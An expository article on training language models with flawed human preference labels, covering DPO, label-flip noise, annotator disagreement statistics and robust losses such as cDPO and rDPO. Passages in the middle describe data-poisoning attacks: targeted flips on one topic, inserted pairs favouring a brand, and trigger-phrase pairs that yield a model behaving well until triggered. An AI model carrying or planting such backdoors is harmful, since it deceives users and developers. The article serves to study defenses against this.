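# Training AI on flawed human feedback: protection against poisoned data and cheaper preference labels

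## How preference labels train a model, and the claim that tolerating errors has two benefits

Preference training is a late stage in building an AI language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good example answers. Developers then show annotators two answers to the same prompt, record which one they think is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these comparisons are often easier to collect than demonstrations written by experts.

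For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a model by checking its answers against known solutions. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that no such check exists for the pace or plot of a story, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data.

Some of the resulting labels are wrong. Annotators get distracted or misjudge a long answer, and somebody with access to the data can swap labels on purpose. Researchers have therefore designed training methods that tolerate wrong labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) claims that these methods both defend against attacks on the dataset and make data cheaper to collect.

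### From a prompt to a preference pair

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise posts from the forum Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date. The next day, he and a girl he met at a festival are going to cycle to the beach. One model summarised the post as a request for advice on what to bring and do on a date with a girl he met a few days ago. Another model also included that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited.

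The researchers wanted summaries that faithfully convey a post to someone who will read nothing else. By that standard, the second summary looks better. If an annotator marks it as better, the dataset gains one preference pair: the prompt $x$ (the post), the preferred answer $y_w$ (w for winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (l for loser). If the annotator clicks the wrong button, or an intruder edits the file, the dataset holds the same three texts with the winner and loser swapped, and nothing in the entry shows the swap.

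### The reward model

The older way of using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by training a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. To connect scores with choices, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

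The left side is the probability that an annotator who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good answer $y$ is, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability of preferring $y_1$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when $y_1$ is one point ahead and 88% when it is two points ahead.

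Nobody can observe the true rewards, so developers fit a model $r_\phi$ to the labels by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over its pairs. The loss is small when the reward model gives high probability to the choices in the dataset. If the model scores the fuller beach summary two points above the other, the loss for that pair is about 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the flipped one. Training on the flipped label reduces this loss by moving the two scores towards the wrong order.

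In the last step the developer trains the language model itself to write answers that earn high scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained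 on.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a second model and a reinforcement-learning stage that is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both, direct preference optimization (DPO), and most of the error-tolerant methods modify it. They begin from a known solution to the maximisation above. For any reward $r$, the best possible language model is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

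where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply straight to the language model. Write $\rho_w$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, the factor by which training has changed the probability of the labelled winner, and $\rho_l$ for the same ratio for the labelled loser. The loss is then

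$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l)\big]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. DPO has no separate reward model because it uses the language model's own probabilities to compute the reward.

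The size of $\beta$ strongly affects how much the model must change. To put 90% on the labelled winner, the model must raise the odds of winner against loser by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$ over the reference model. That is 81 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 3.5 billion for $\beta = 0.1$. Even the larger factor can come from modest changes per token, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the whole change fell on a 40-token winner, each token would need to become about 1.7 times as likely.

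### How hard one label pushes

Training proceeds by small steps that reduce the loss. Write $p_\theta = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$ for the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,(1 - p_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

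A step against this gradient makes the labelled winner more likely and the labelled loser less likely. The factor $1 - p_\theta$ is the gradient weight, which scales the pair's effect on the model. When training starts, the model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong.

Later in training, correct and flipped labels get different weights. Suppose other pairs have already led the model to favour summaries that keep the important facts, so it gives the fuller beach summary a 90% chance of being preferred. If the label is correct, the pair's weight has dropped to 0.1. If somebody flipped the label, the labelled winner is the thinner summary. The model gives that summary only a 10% chance, so the pair's weight is 0.9, nine times what it would be with the correct label.

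With clean data, this weighting makes sense because the pairs the model gets wrong are the ones it can still learn from. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simplified version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. So a designer who wants to tolerate labeling errors has to change the weight rather than delete it, and the change has to preserve the influence of correct labels that the model disagrees with.

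### Win rates and datasets

Researchers usually report the results of preference training as a win rate. They give the trained model a set of test prompts and ask a judge whether each answer is better than a comparison answer. Xu and colleagues calculate the win rate as the number of wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. Their comparison answers come from the model before preference training, so 50% means the judge saw no overall improvement.

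The judges have changed over time. Stiennon and colleagues used people, who preferred summaries from a model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Rafailov and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 and checked it against human judges. In their test of DPO against conventional RLHF, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (67% to 70%, against 65%). But the wording of GPT-4's instructions changed which method won. People gave DPO a win rate of 58%, while GPT-4 gave it 54% when asked to consider concision and 47% when not. Xu and colleagues use two later AI judges, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, use a large reward model as the judge and treat its scores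 as the truth. Win rates from different papers are hard to compare directly because both the judge and the opponent may differ.

A second measure, accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model's implicit reward is higher for the labelled winner. It doesn't require a judge, but it is informative only if the held-out labels are mostly right.

Five public datasets supply most of the pairs in the experiments that bear on the claim:

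- TL;DR, from Stiennon and colleagues, has 64,832 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, made by labellers whom the researchers trained and monitored.
- For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn or, in separate sessions, the more harmful.
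- Stanford Human Preferences contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments that Stanford researchers labelled without hiring anyone: if the later comment has the higher score, it counts as the preferred one.
- UltraFeedback, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, covers about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all scored by GPT-4.
- HelpSteer3-Preference, from Wang and colleagues, has 40,476 samples, each judged by three to five people, with specialists for science, code and languages other than English.

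HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are still commonly used to test error-tolerant training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), for instance, flips labels in both datasets to evaluate its method.

### The claim as an argument

The claim itself takes up one sentence in the introduction to *When Human Preferences Flip*, which first appeared in December 2025 and then at the AAAI conference in 2026. Since errors are bound to enter the data, Xu and colleagues write, robust alignment algorithms help with "defending potential dataset attacks" and also with "reducing the costs of collecting clean data". They cite nothing for either benefit. Their own method estimates how likely each label is to be flipped, and the paper's experiments test it on simulated flips, with no attacker choosing targets and no price on a label. So the sentence is a motivation for the work more than a finding of it. It is still a reasonable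 thing to think, and it rests on four premises:

1. Wrong labels damage the trained model.
2. Developers can make training less sensitive to wrong labels.
3. An attacker's labels are wrong labels, so tolerance of wrong labels is a defence.
4. Cheap labels are wrong more often than expensive ones, so tolerance lets a developer buy the cheap ones and save money.

Xu and colleagues support the first premise by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by as much as 30 points, though only where the data were already very noisy. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives mathematical support for the second premise. It assumes that every label has the same known chance of being flipped and constructs a loss that equals, on average, the loss on the unflipped labels.

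The third premise follows from how Xu and colleagues set up the problem. In their model, an annotator first labels according to their true intention, and an outside factor, such as distraction or malicious alteration, may then flip the label. The same flip probability covers both kinds of error.

Bai and colleagues already worked from something like the fourth premise when they made HH-RLHF. They spot-checked their workers' writing instead of filtering the workers by label quality, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be about as good value for money as a smaller, more carefully validated one. They later found that workers and researchers agreed on labels only about 63% of the time. *PORT* (2026) likewise gives the high cost of large-scale annotation as a reason its quality suffers.

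However, premises 3 and 4 need different kinds of tolerance, even though both are called "robust". If careless workers randomly flip 20% of the labels in a dataset of 60,000 pairs, 12,000 labels are wrong, but a topic with 100 pairs still has about 80 correct ones, and a method that copes with errors on average can learn from that majority. If an attacker instead flips all 100 labels on one topic, that topic has no correct majority to learn from. Those flips are less than 0.2% of the dataset, and a random audit of 500 pairs would find fewer than one of them on average.

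*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes this harsher form of the defender's problem, in which an attacker may flip any set of up to $K$ labels. The defender sees the possibly altered data and an upper bound on $K$, but has no clean labels to check against. Training must stay close to what clean data would have produced, whichever labels the attacker flipped. A developer who buys cheap labels only needs the errors to do limited harm on average and the savings to exceed the cost of that harm.

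## What counts as a wrong label, and how much harm wrong labels do

Suppose that 70% of competent, careful readers would choose the fuller summary of the beach post (A), while the other 30% would choose the thinner one (B) because they want something they can take in at a glance. If a developer asks many such readers, 30% of the labels will favour B without anyone having made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model represents this honest disagreement as a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, and a reward model that fits the labels as they stand will learn that gap.

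Now let the same readers click the wrong button 20% of the time, whichever summary they prefer. Of those who prefer A, four in five still vote for it, and of those who prefer B, one in five votes for A by accident. The share of labels for A becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Xu and colleagues write this relation as

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share before any flips, $\varepsilon$ the flip rate and $\tilde p$ the share that ends up in the dataset. The learned reward gap is now $\log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$. It is a good deal smaller, but it still favours A, and rearranging the formula shows why:

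$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Uniform flips, which change each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, multiply the majority's lead by $1-2\varepsilon$. They reverse it only if $\varepsilon$ is above one half.

Random label flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. If 99% of readers prefer A, the true gap in log-odds is 4.60, and a 20% flip rate cuts it to 1.35, because the share of labels for A can't rise above 80% however bad B is. A reward model trained on such labels will score a dreadful answer as merely a poor one. Flips also shrink the majority's lead, so detecting it takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. The multiple is 2.8 at a 20% flip rate, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%, so 100,000 pairs with 45% flips give about as much information as 1,000 clean ones.

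### Errors that more labels will not fix

Much of the theory of error-tolerant training, including that of Chowdhury and colleagues, assumes uniform flips. Real mistakes are less evenly spread. People slip more often when two answers are close in quality, and Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, describe such pair-dependent flips with a variant of the Bradley-Terry formula:

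$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(A) - r^*(B)}{\omega}\right)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $\omega$ is the annotators' uncertainty. At $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. As $\omega$ grows, the labels become more random, and pairs with similar rewards approach a 50/50 split first. At $\omega = 2$ the share for A in the beach example drops from 70% to 60%, while the share for the better answer in a pair with a reward gap of 5 drops only from 99% to 92%.

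Xu and colleagues also let the flip probability depend on the length of the answers, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and the gap between their implicit rewards. They reason that long or difficult texts put more load on the annotator.

Pair-dependent flips do fairly little harm as long as each pair's flip probability stays below one half. But suppose annotators skim two long answers and, 60% of the time, pick the one they would have rejected on a careful reading. If 70% would have chosen A after reading carefully, A's share falls to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%. B now gets most of the labels, and buying more from the same people only increases the reward model's confidence in B.

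Errors that a whole group of annotators shares can easily cross that line. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A majority of ten such workers might choose the answer with the dead link every time. In early versions of the harmlessness task, workers had to provoke the model into harmful behaviour while picking the less harmful of its replies, which confused them and often led to errors in the data. Many of those errors would have been prevented by clearer instructions, but not by a larger sample.

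Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give the example of an untrained annotator who favours a household robot that works fast over one that takes care not to break things. They also worry about annotators who mislabel on purpose. To cover both, they give each pair $i$ a disturbance of its own:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r^*(A) - r^*(B) + \delta_i\big)$$

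The disturbance $\delta_i$ is zero for most pairs and arbitrary for the rest, where someone may have chosen it to mislead. A value of −5 lowers the share for A in the beach example from 70% to under 2%, which no uniform flip rate below one half could do. Bukharin and colleagues note that this setting is generally harder than one with random flips. It describes targeted attacks well, such as flipping every label on one topic.

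An attacker who can add preference pairs to the data doesn't need to flip existing labels, because they write the prompt and both answers as well as the label. Suppose the prompts ask for advice on laptops, both answers in each pair are sensible, and the preferred one always recommends the same brand. A reviewer who checks these labels one by one may agree with all of them. In that case, the attack contains no wrong label that an audit could find.

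Inserted pairs can also carry a trigger, a rare word or phrase that the attacker puts in the prompt. If the pairs with the trigger mark harmful answers as preferred and all the other pairs are normal, training may produce a model that behaves well until a user types the trigger. The flip formula has no term for inserted pairs or triggers, because it covers only wrong labels in a fixed set of pairs.

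### Measuring errors by disagreement

Nobody has a list of the wrong labels in a real dataset, so researchers mostly measure how often two sources of labels differ. Gao and colleagues collected such figures from earlier work and called them noise rates:

| Source of the labels | Data | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (questions for chat assistants) | 19–37% |
| AI models as annotators | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
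| AI models as annotators | TL;DR | 22% |
| AI models as annotators | Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) | 22–36% |
| AI models as annotators | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | about 28–30% |
| AI models as annotators | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |
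| Reward models | WebGPT (OpenAI's question-answering data) | 35% |

The top row is now routinely cited for the claim that between a fifth and two fifths of human labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the 19–37% to crowd workers, but the figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), whose 58 annotators were mostly graduate students and were considered experts by the researchers. Two annotators agreed on 81% of comparisons where neither called a tie, and on 63% when ties counted as a third verdict. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives the 19–37% range, which therefore measures how often two skilled people differ. Its upper end includes cases where one of them preferred an answer and the other saw no difference.

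Some of those differences were probably slips. When an annotator's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the annotator GPT-4's choice. The annotators found it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. The 34% may overstate the share of slips, because people can be persuaded to give up a sound opinion.

The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF has a similar history. It comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unrepresentative because their preference models were several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Later papers have described the figure less carefully. For example, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes it as agreement between annotators.

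How many labels are wrong if two people agree 63% of the time? It depends entirely on what one assumes about them:

- If the researchers are always right, the workers are wrong 37% of the time.
- If researchers and workers err independently and equally often, they disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Setting this to 0.37 gives an error rate of about 25% for each.
- If nobody errs and competent people simply split 75 to 25 on every pair, two of them will agree with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%.

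An agreement rate of 63% is therefore compatible with any error rate from zero to 37%. The true error rate could be even higher if workers make the same mistakes, because workers who are all fooled by dead links still agree with one another.

Disagreement also depends on what annotators have to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.53% when they judged safety separately. Part of the disagreement over the overall preference presumably came from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently. When Banerjee and colleagues had the same two people label 50 comparisons per task, the two agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons. With so few comparisons, each figure could easily be off by ten points. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge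 with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the quality gap between the two chatbots widened.

Software estimates of the share of wrong labels are no firmer. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of Stanford Human Preferences. If 48% of the labels in the last dataset really were wrong, they would be little better than random, but in the table of Gao and colleagues, a reward model disagreed with 26% of the same data.

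The figures are probably high partly because Pan and colleagues work with scores for single answers. Their count for HH-RLHF, 321,600 samples, is about twice the number of pairs in its training set, so the program apparently judged each answer on its own. A decent answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. The figures for HH-RLHF are 37% from the researchers' check, 39% from Cleanlab and the 25–30% that Im and Li cite, but none of these is a count of wrong labels.

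A different approach is to compare one person's ratings of the same or similar content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one annotator had rated identical or very similar content more than once. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By that standard, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as maximally harmful and a reworded version as not harmful at all.

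The researchers then examined the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which the text was identical. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. These cases complicate the definition of a wrong label. If a person has no preference between two greetings, neither label is wrong, and changing the label gains nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences. Their percentages also come from ratings on a scale, so they don't apply directly to preference pairs.

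In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random inconsistency should have left the average about the same. Some of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if any of it is real, a training method that assumes labels are flipped equally often in both directions will correct for the wrong pattern of errors. PluriHarms also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen out unreliable annotators in advance.

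### The experiment of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by treating a model's scores as correct. For each of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preference pairs to provide those scores. They then used T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, to generate eight answers to each prompt, and grouped the answers at random into four pairs. They simulated annotators who labelled the pairs with a controlled error rate, and trained T5-Large on the labels with DPO. They also used the 11-billion-parameter model to judge the new answers against answers from before DPO.

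The simulated annotators made errors in one of three ways. Some flipped the correct label with a fixed probability. Others followed the pair-dependent formula that Im and Li also use, with a temperature $\gamma$ in place of $\omega$. The rest added normally distributed errors to the two scores and picked whichever answer then scored higher, which imitates a reward model that has imperfectly learned people's preferences. The researchers repeated training five to ten times for each setting.

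At flip rates below 30%, raising the flip rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training was still better than no training at a flip rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50% on both tasks. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%, so the training did harm.

Other papers often cite this result without explaining that the size of the drop depends on how many labels were already wrong. The abstract says that a ten-point increase "can lead to" a 30-point drop, and Xu and colleagues repeat it as a 10% increase that can bring a 30% decrease, without giving the starting point. In the experiment, going from 10% to 20% wrong labels caused a drop of less than ten points, though a reader of these summaries could easily expect 30. The large drop occurred only just before the labels became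 random.

The curve has roughly the shape implied by the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% cuts a dataset's effective size to a little over half, which hardly matters if the dataset was large. Raising it from 40% to 50% removes all the information that was left.

This supports the view that wrong labels damage the model, but it also weakens the case for methods designed to tolerate them. If ordinary DPO loses only a modest amount of performance when 20% or 30% of labels are randomly wrong, a developer with cheap labels of that quality can recover only that modest amount by using a robust loss function. Robust methods could help most at error rates above 40%, but even the highest measured rates for human labels come near that level only if every disagreement counts as an error.

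Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of error at the same rate, and concluded that the error rate matters but the type does not. The design of the simulated annotators limits that conclusion, because they were more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. None of them shared a misconception about a whole class of answers or deliberately chose which pairs to mislabel.

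Oddly, the experiment's noise rate includes honest disagreement. At a temperature of $\gamma = 1$, the pair-dependent annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so their minority votes are honest disagreement of the kind in the beach example. Under the settings that Gao and colleagues list, these annotators would still have a noise rate of 20–25% on the summaries and 25–30% on the dialogues. Preference training is designed for labels of this sort, which may be partly why DPO performed so well with them.

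The researchers also tested whether stronger regularization, meaning tighter limits on how closely a model can fit its training data, would reduce the damage. Raising $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, above its default of 0.5 did not help, and it sometimes made results worse on the summaries. Raising the dropout rate, the share of the network that training switches off at random at each step, markedly reduced performance. Both measures may hinder learning from correct labels as much as from wrong ones. Removing low-confidence pairs helped against the two types of error that depend on the pair, but not against uniform flips.

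### Theory and larger models since 2025

T5-Large is tiny by current standards, and Gao and colleagues left open whether their curve would hold for other models. Im and Li studied the question mathematically, using a simplified language model that answers each prompt with one of two tokens. Each prompt is a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, which roughly matches the internal representations of Llama models. The points form two clusters, one for each correct answer, and $\gamma$ (unrelated to the temperature above) measures how tight the clusters are. The model is trained for a limited number of steps on $N$ pairs with uniform flips.

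Provided the clusters also point in sufficiently different directions, Im and Li prove that the flip rate can go as high as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

while the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays, with high probability, below

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The $\mathcal{O}$ hides another constant, but the square root shows how the safe range grows with the dataset: it is 0.083 for 1,000 pairs and 0.011 for 100,000. With tight clusters and plenty of data, the model can therefore rank almost every new pair correctly until the flip rate gets close to 50%. With looser clusters, the number of pairs it needs grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. The second part of that expression is the factor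 from the beach example.

Im and Li then fine-tuned three Llama models on Anthropic's datasets of statements that do or do not express a given behaviour, flipping between zero and 50% of the labels. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the model's representations of the two sorts of statement were far apart, and accuracy stayed high until the flip rate was high. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were closer together, and accuracy began to decline steadily at a lower flip rate. The 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions separated the statements best and stayed accurate at the highest flip rates. The 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both measures.

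So the same labels can do more harm to a weaker model. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training and use an error-tolerant method only if the separation is poor. That seems sensible, though sorting short statements is much simpler than learning which of two long answers people prefer.

*PORT* reports results for open-ended dialogue using LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-4B. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 59.3% after the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, 56.8% after 30% and 53.4% after 40%. The data already contained errors, so if a quarter of the original labels were wrong, the true error rates would be 35%, 40% and 45%. Performance declined less steeply than Gao and colleagues found at such rates, but the judges and training data differ too much to attribute this to *PORT*'s larger models. At 40%, pair-dependent flips resulted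 in a win rate of 53.5%, almost the same as with uniform flips.

Reward models show a similar tolerance for wrong labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes tests of a Llama-3.1-8B reward model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences. When random labels replaced 25% of the real ones, the model scored 80.4% on the RewardBench test set, close to its score without corruption. When all the labels were random, it scored 53.2%, about the level of guessing.

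Randomizing 25% of the labels flips only about 12.5% of them, because a random label is right about half the time. That is well inside the range where Gao and colleagues also saw little damage. Systematic shifts in the labels had little effect on accuracy on a second test set, RM-Bench, which stayed between 64.7% and 67.3%. An error that annotators share may do little harm if it changes how strongly they seem to prefer an answer but not which answer they prefer. Scores on safety questions also held up in every condition except the one with fully random labels. This fits Im and Li's finding that clear-cut preferences can be learned despite more label errors.

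In all these experiments, the wrong labels are chosen at random or by a fixed rule. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold if each label has its own flip probability, with $\varepsilon$ replaced by the average. That presumably requires the probabilities to be unrelated to content, unlike those of the annotators who skim long answers. Im and Li also consider the worst possible arrangement of at most $N^c$ wrong labels, with $c$ between zero and one. For 100,000 pairs and $c = 0.5$, that is at most 316 labels, or about 0.3% of the data. They expect the error bound to be higher than in their theorem by an amount that depends on the geometry of the data, but they do not calculate it.

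## Correcting for a known rate of wrong labels

If a developer knows that 20% of the labels were flipped at random, but not which ones, they can't repair the individual labels. They can, however, train with a loss that compensates for the average effect of the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues derived such a loss for DPO.

For one preference pair, the model's margin $h$ is the implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser. The DPO loss on the pair is $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$. Swapping winner and loser changes the sign of the margin, so if $h^*$ is the margin under the original label, $h$ equals $h^*$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $-h^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$.

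A loss is unbiased if its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the original label, $\ell(h^*)$, whatever the model. Ordinary DPO doesn't have this property:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h)] = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h^*) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h^*) = \ell(h^*) + \varepsilon h^*$$

The last step uses the identity $\ell(-h) = \ell(h) + h$. The extra term, $\varepsilon h^*$, penalizes confidence in the original label. If the model gives the original winner a probability of 90%, the loss on the original label is 0.11, but the average loss with a 20% chance of a flip is 0.54. Lowering the probability to 80% reduces that average to 0.50. So DPO with many such labels will settle at 80%, even if every careful reader prefers the same answer.

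### Conservative DPO and robust DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed a simple adjustment in a 2023 note. If a label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the model should treat it as 80% evidence for one answer and 20% for the other. Machine-learning researchers call this label smoothing, and Mitchell called his version conservative DPO, or cDPO:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cDPO}}(h) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)$$

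Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same formula from the probability of seeing a given label after flips, $(1-\varepsilon)p_\theta + \varepsilon(1-p_\theta)$. The exact loss is the negative logarithm of this mixture. Averaging the negative logarithms of $p_\theta$ and $1-p_\theta$ with the same weights gives the cDPO loss, which by Jensen's inequality is never smaller than the exact loss.

Conservative DPO is also biased. It has the same form as the average of the ordinary loss over flips, so applying it to labels that already contain flips amounts to flipping them a second time. Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the reversed term and rescales the result:

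$$\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(h) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To check that it is unbiased, average over the two cases. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is the original one, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the two losses trade places:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(h)] = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(h^*) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-h^*)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-h^*) - \varepsilon\,\ell(h^*)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

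The terms in $\ell(-h^*)$ cancel, leaving $\ell(h^*)$ multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$. This factor equals $1-2\varepsilon$, so the average is $\ell(h^*)$. The proof does not depend on the logistic form of the loss, so Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same correction to reward models and to other preference losses.

In the beach example, 70% of careful readers prefer the fuller summary, but flipping 20% of the labels reduces its share to 62%. With many labels on this pair and the correct $\varepsilon$, DPO learns a 62% preference for the fuller summary, cDPO learns 57%, and rDPO recovers the original 70%.

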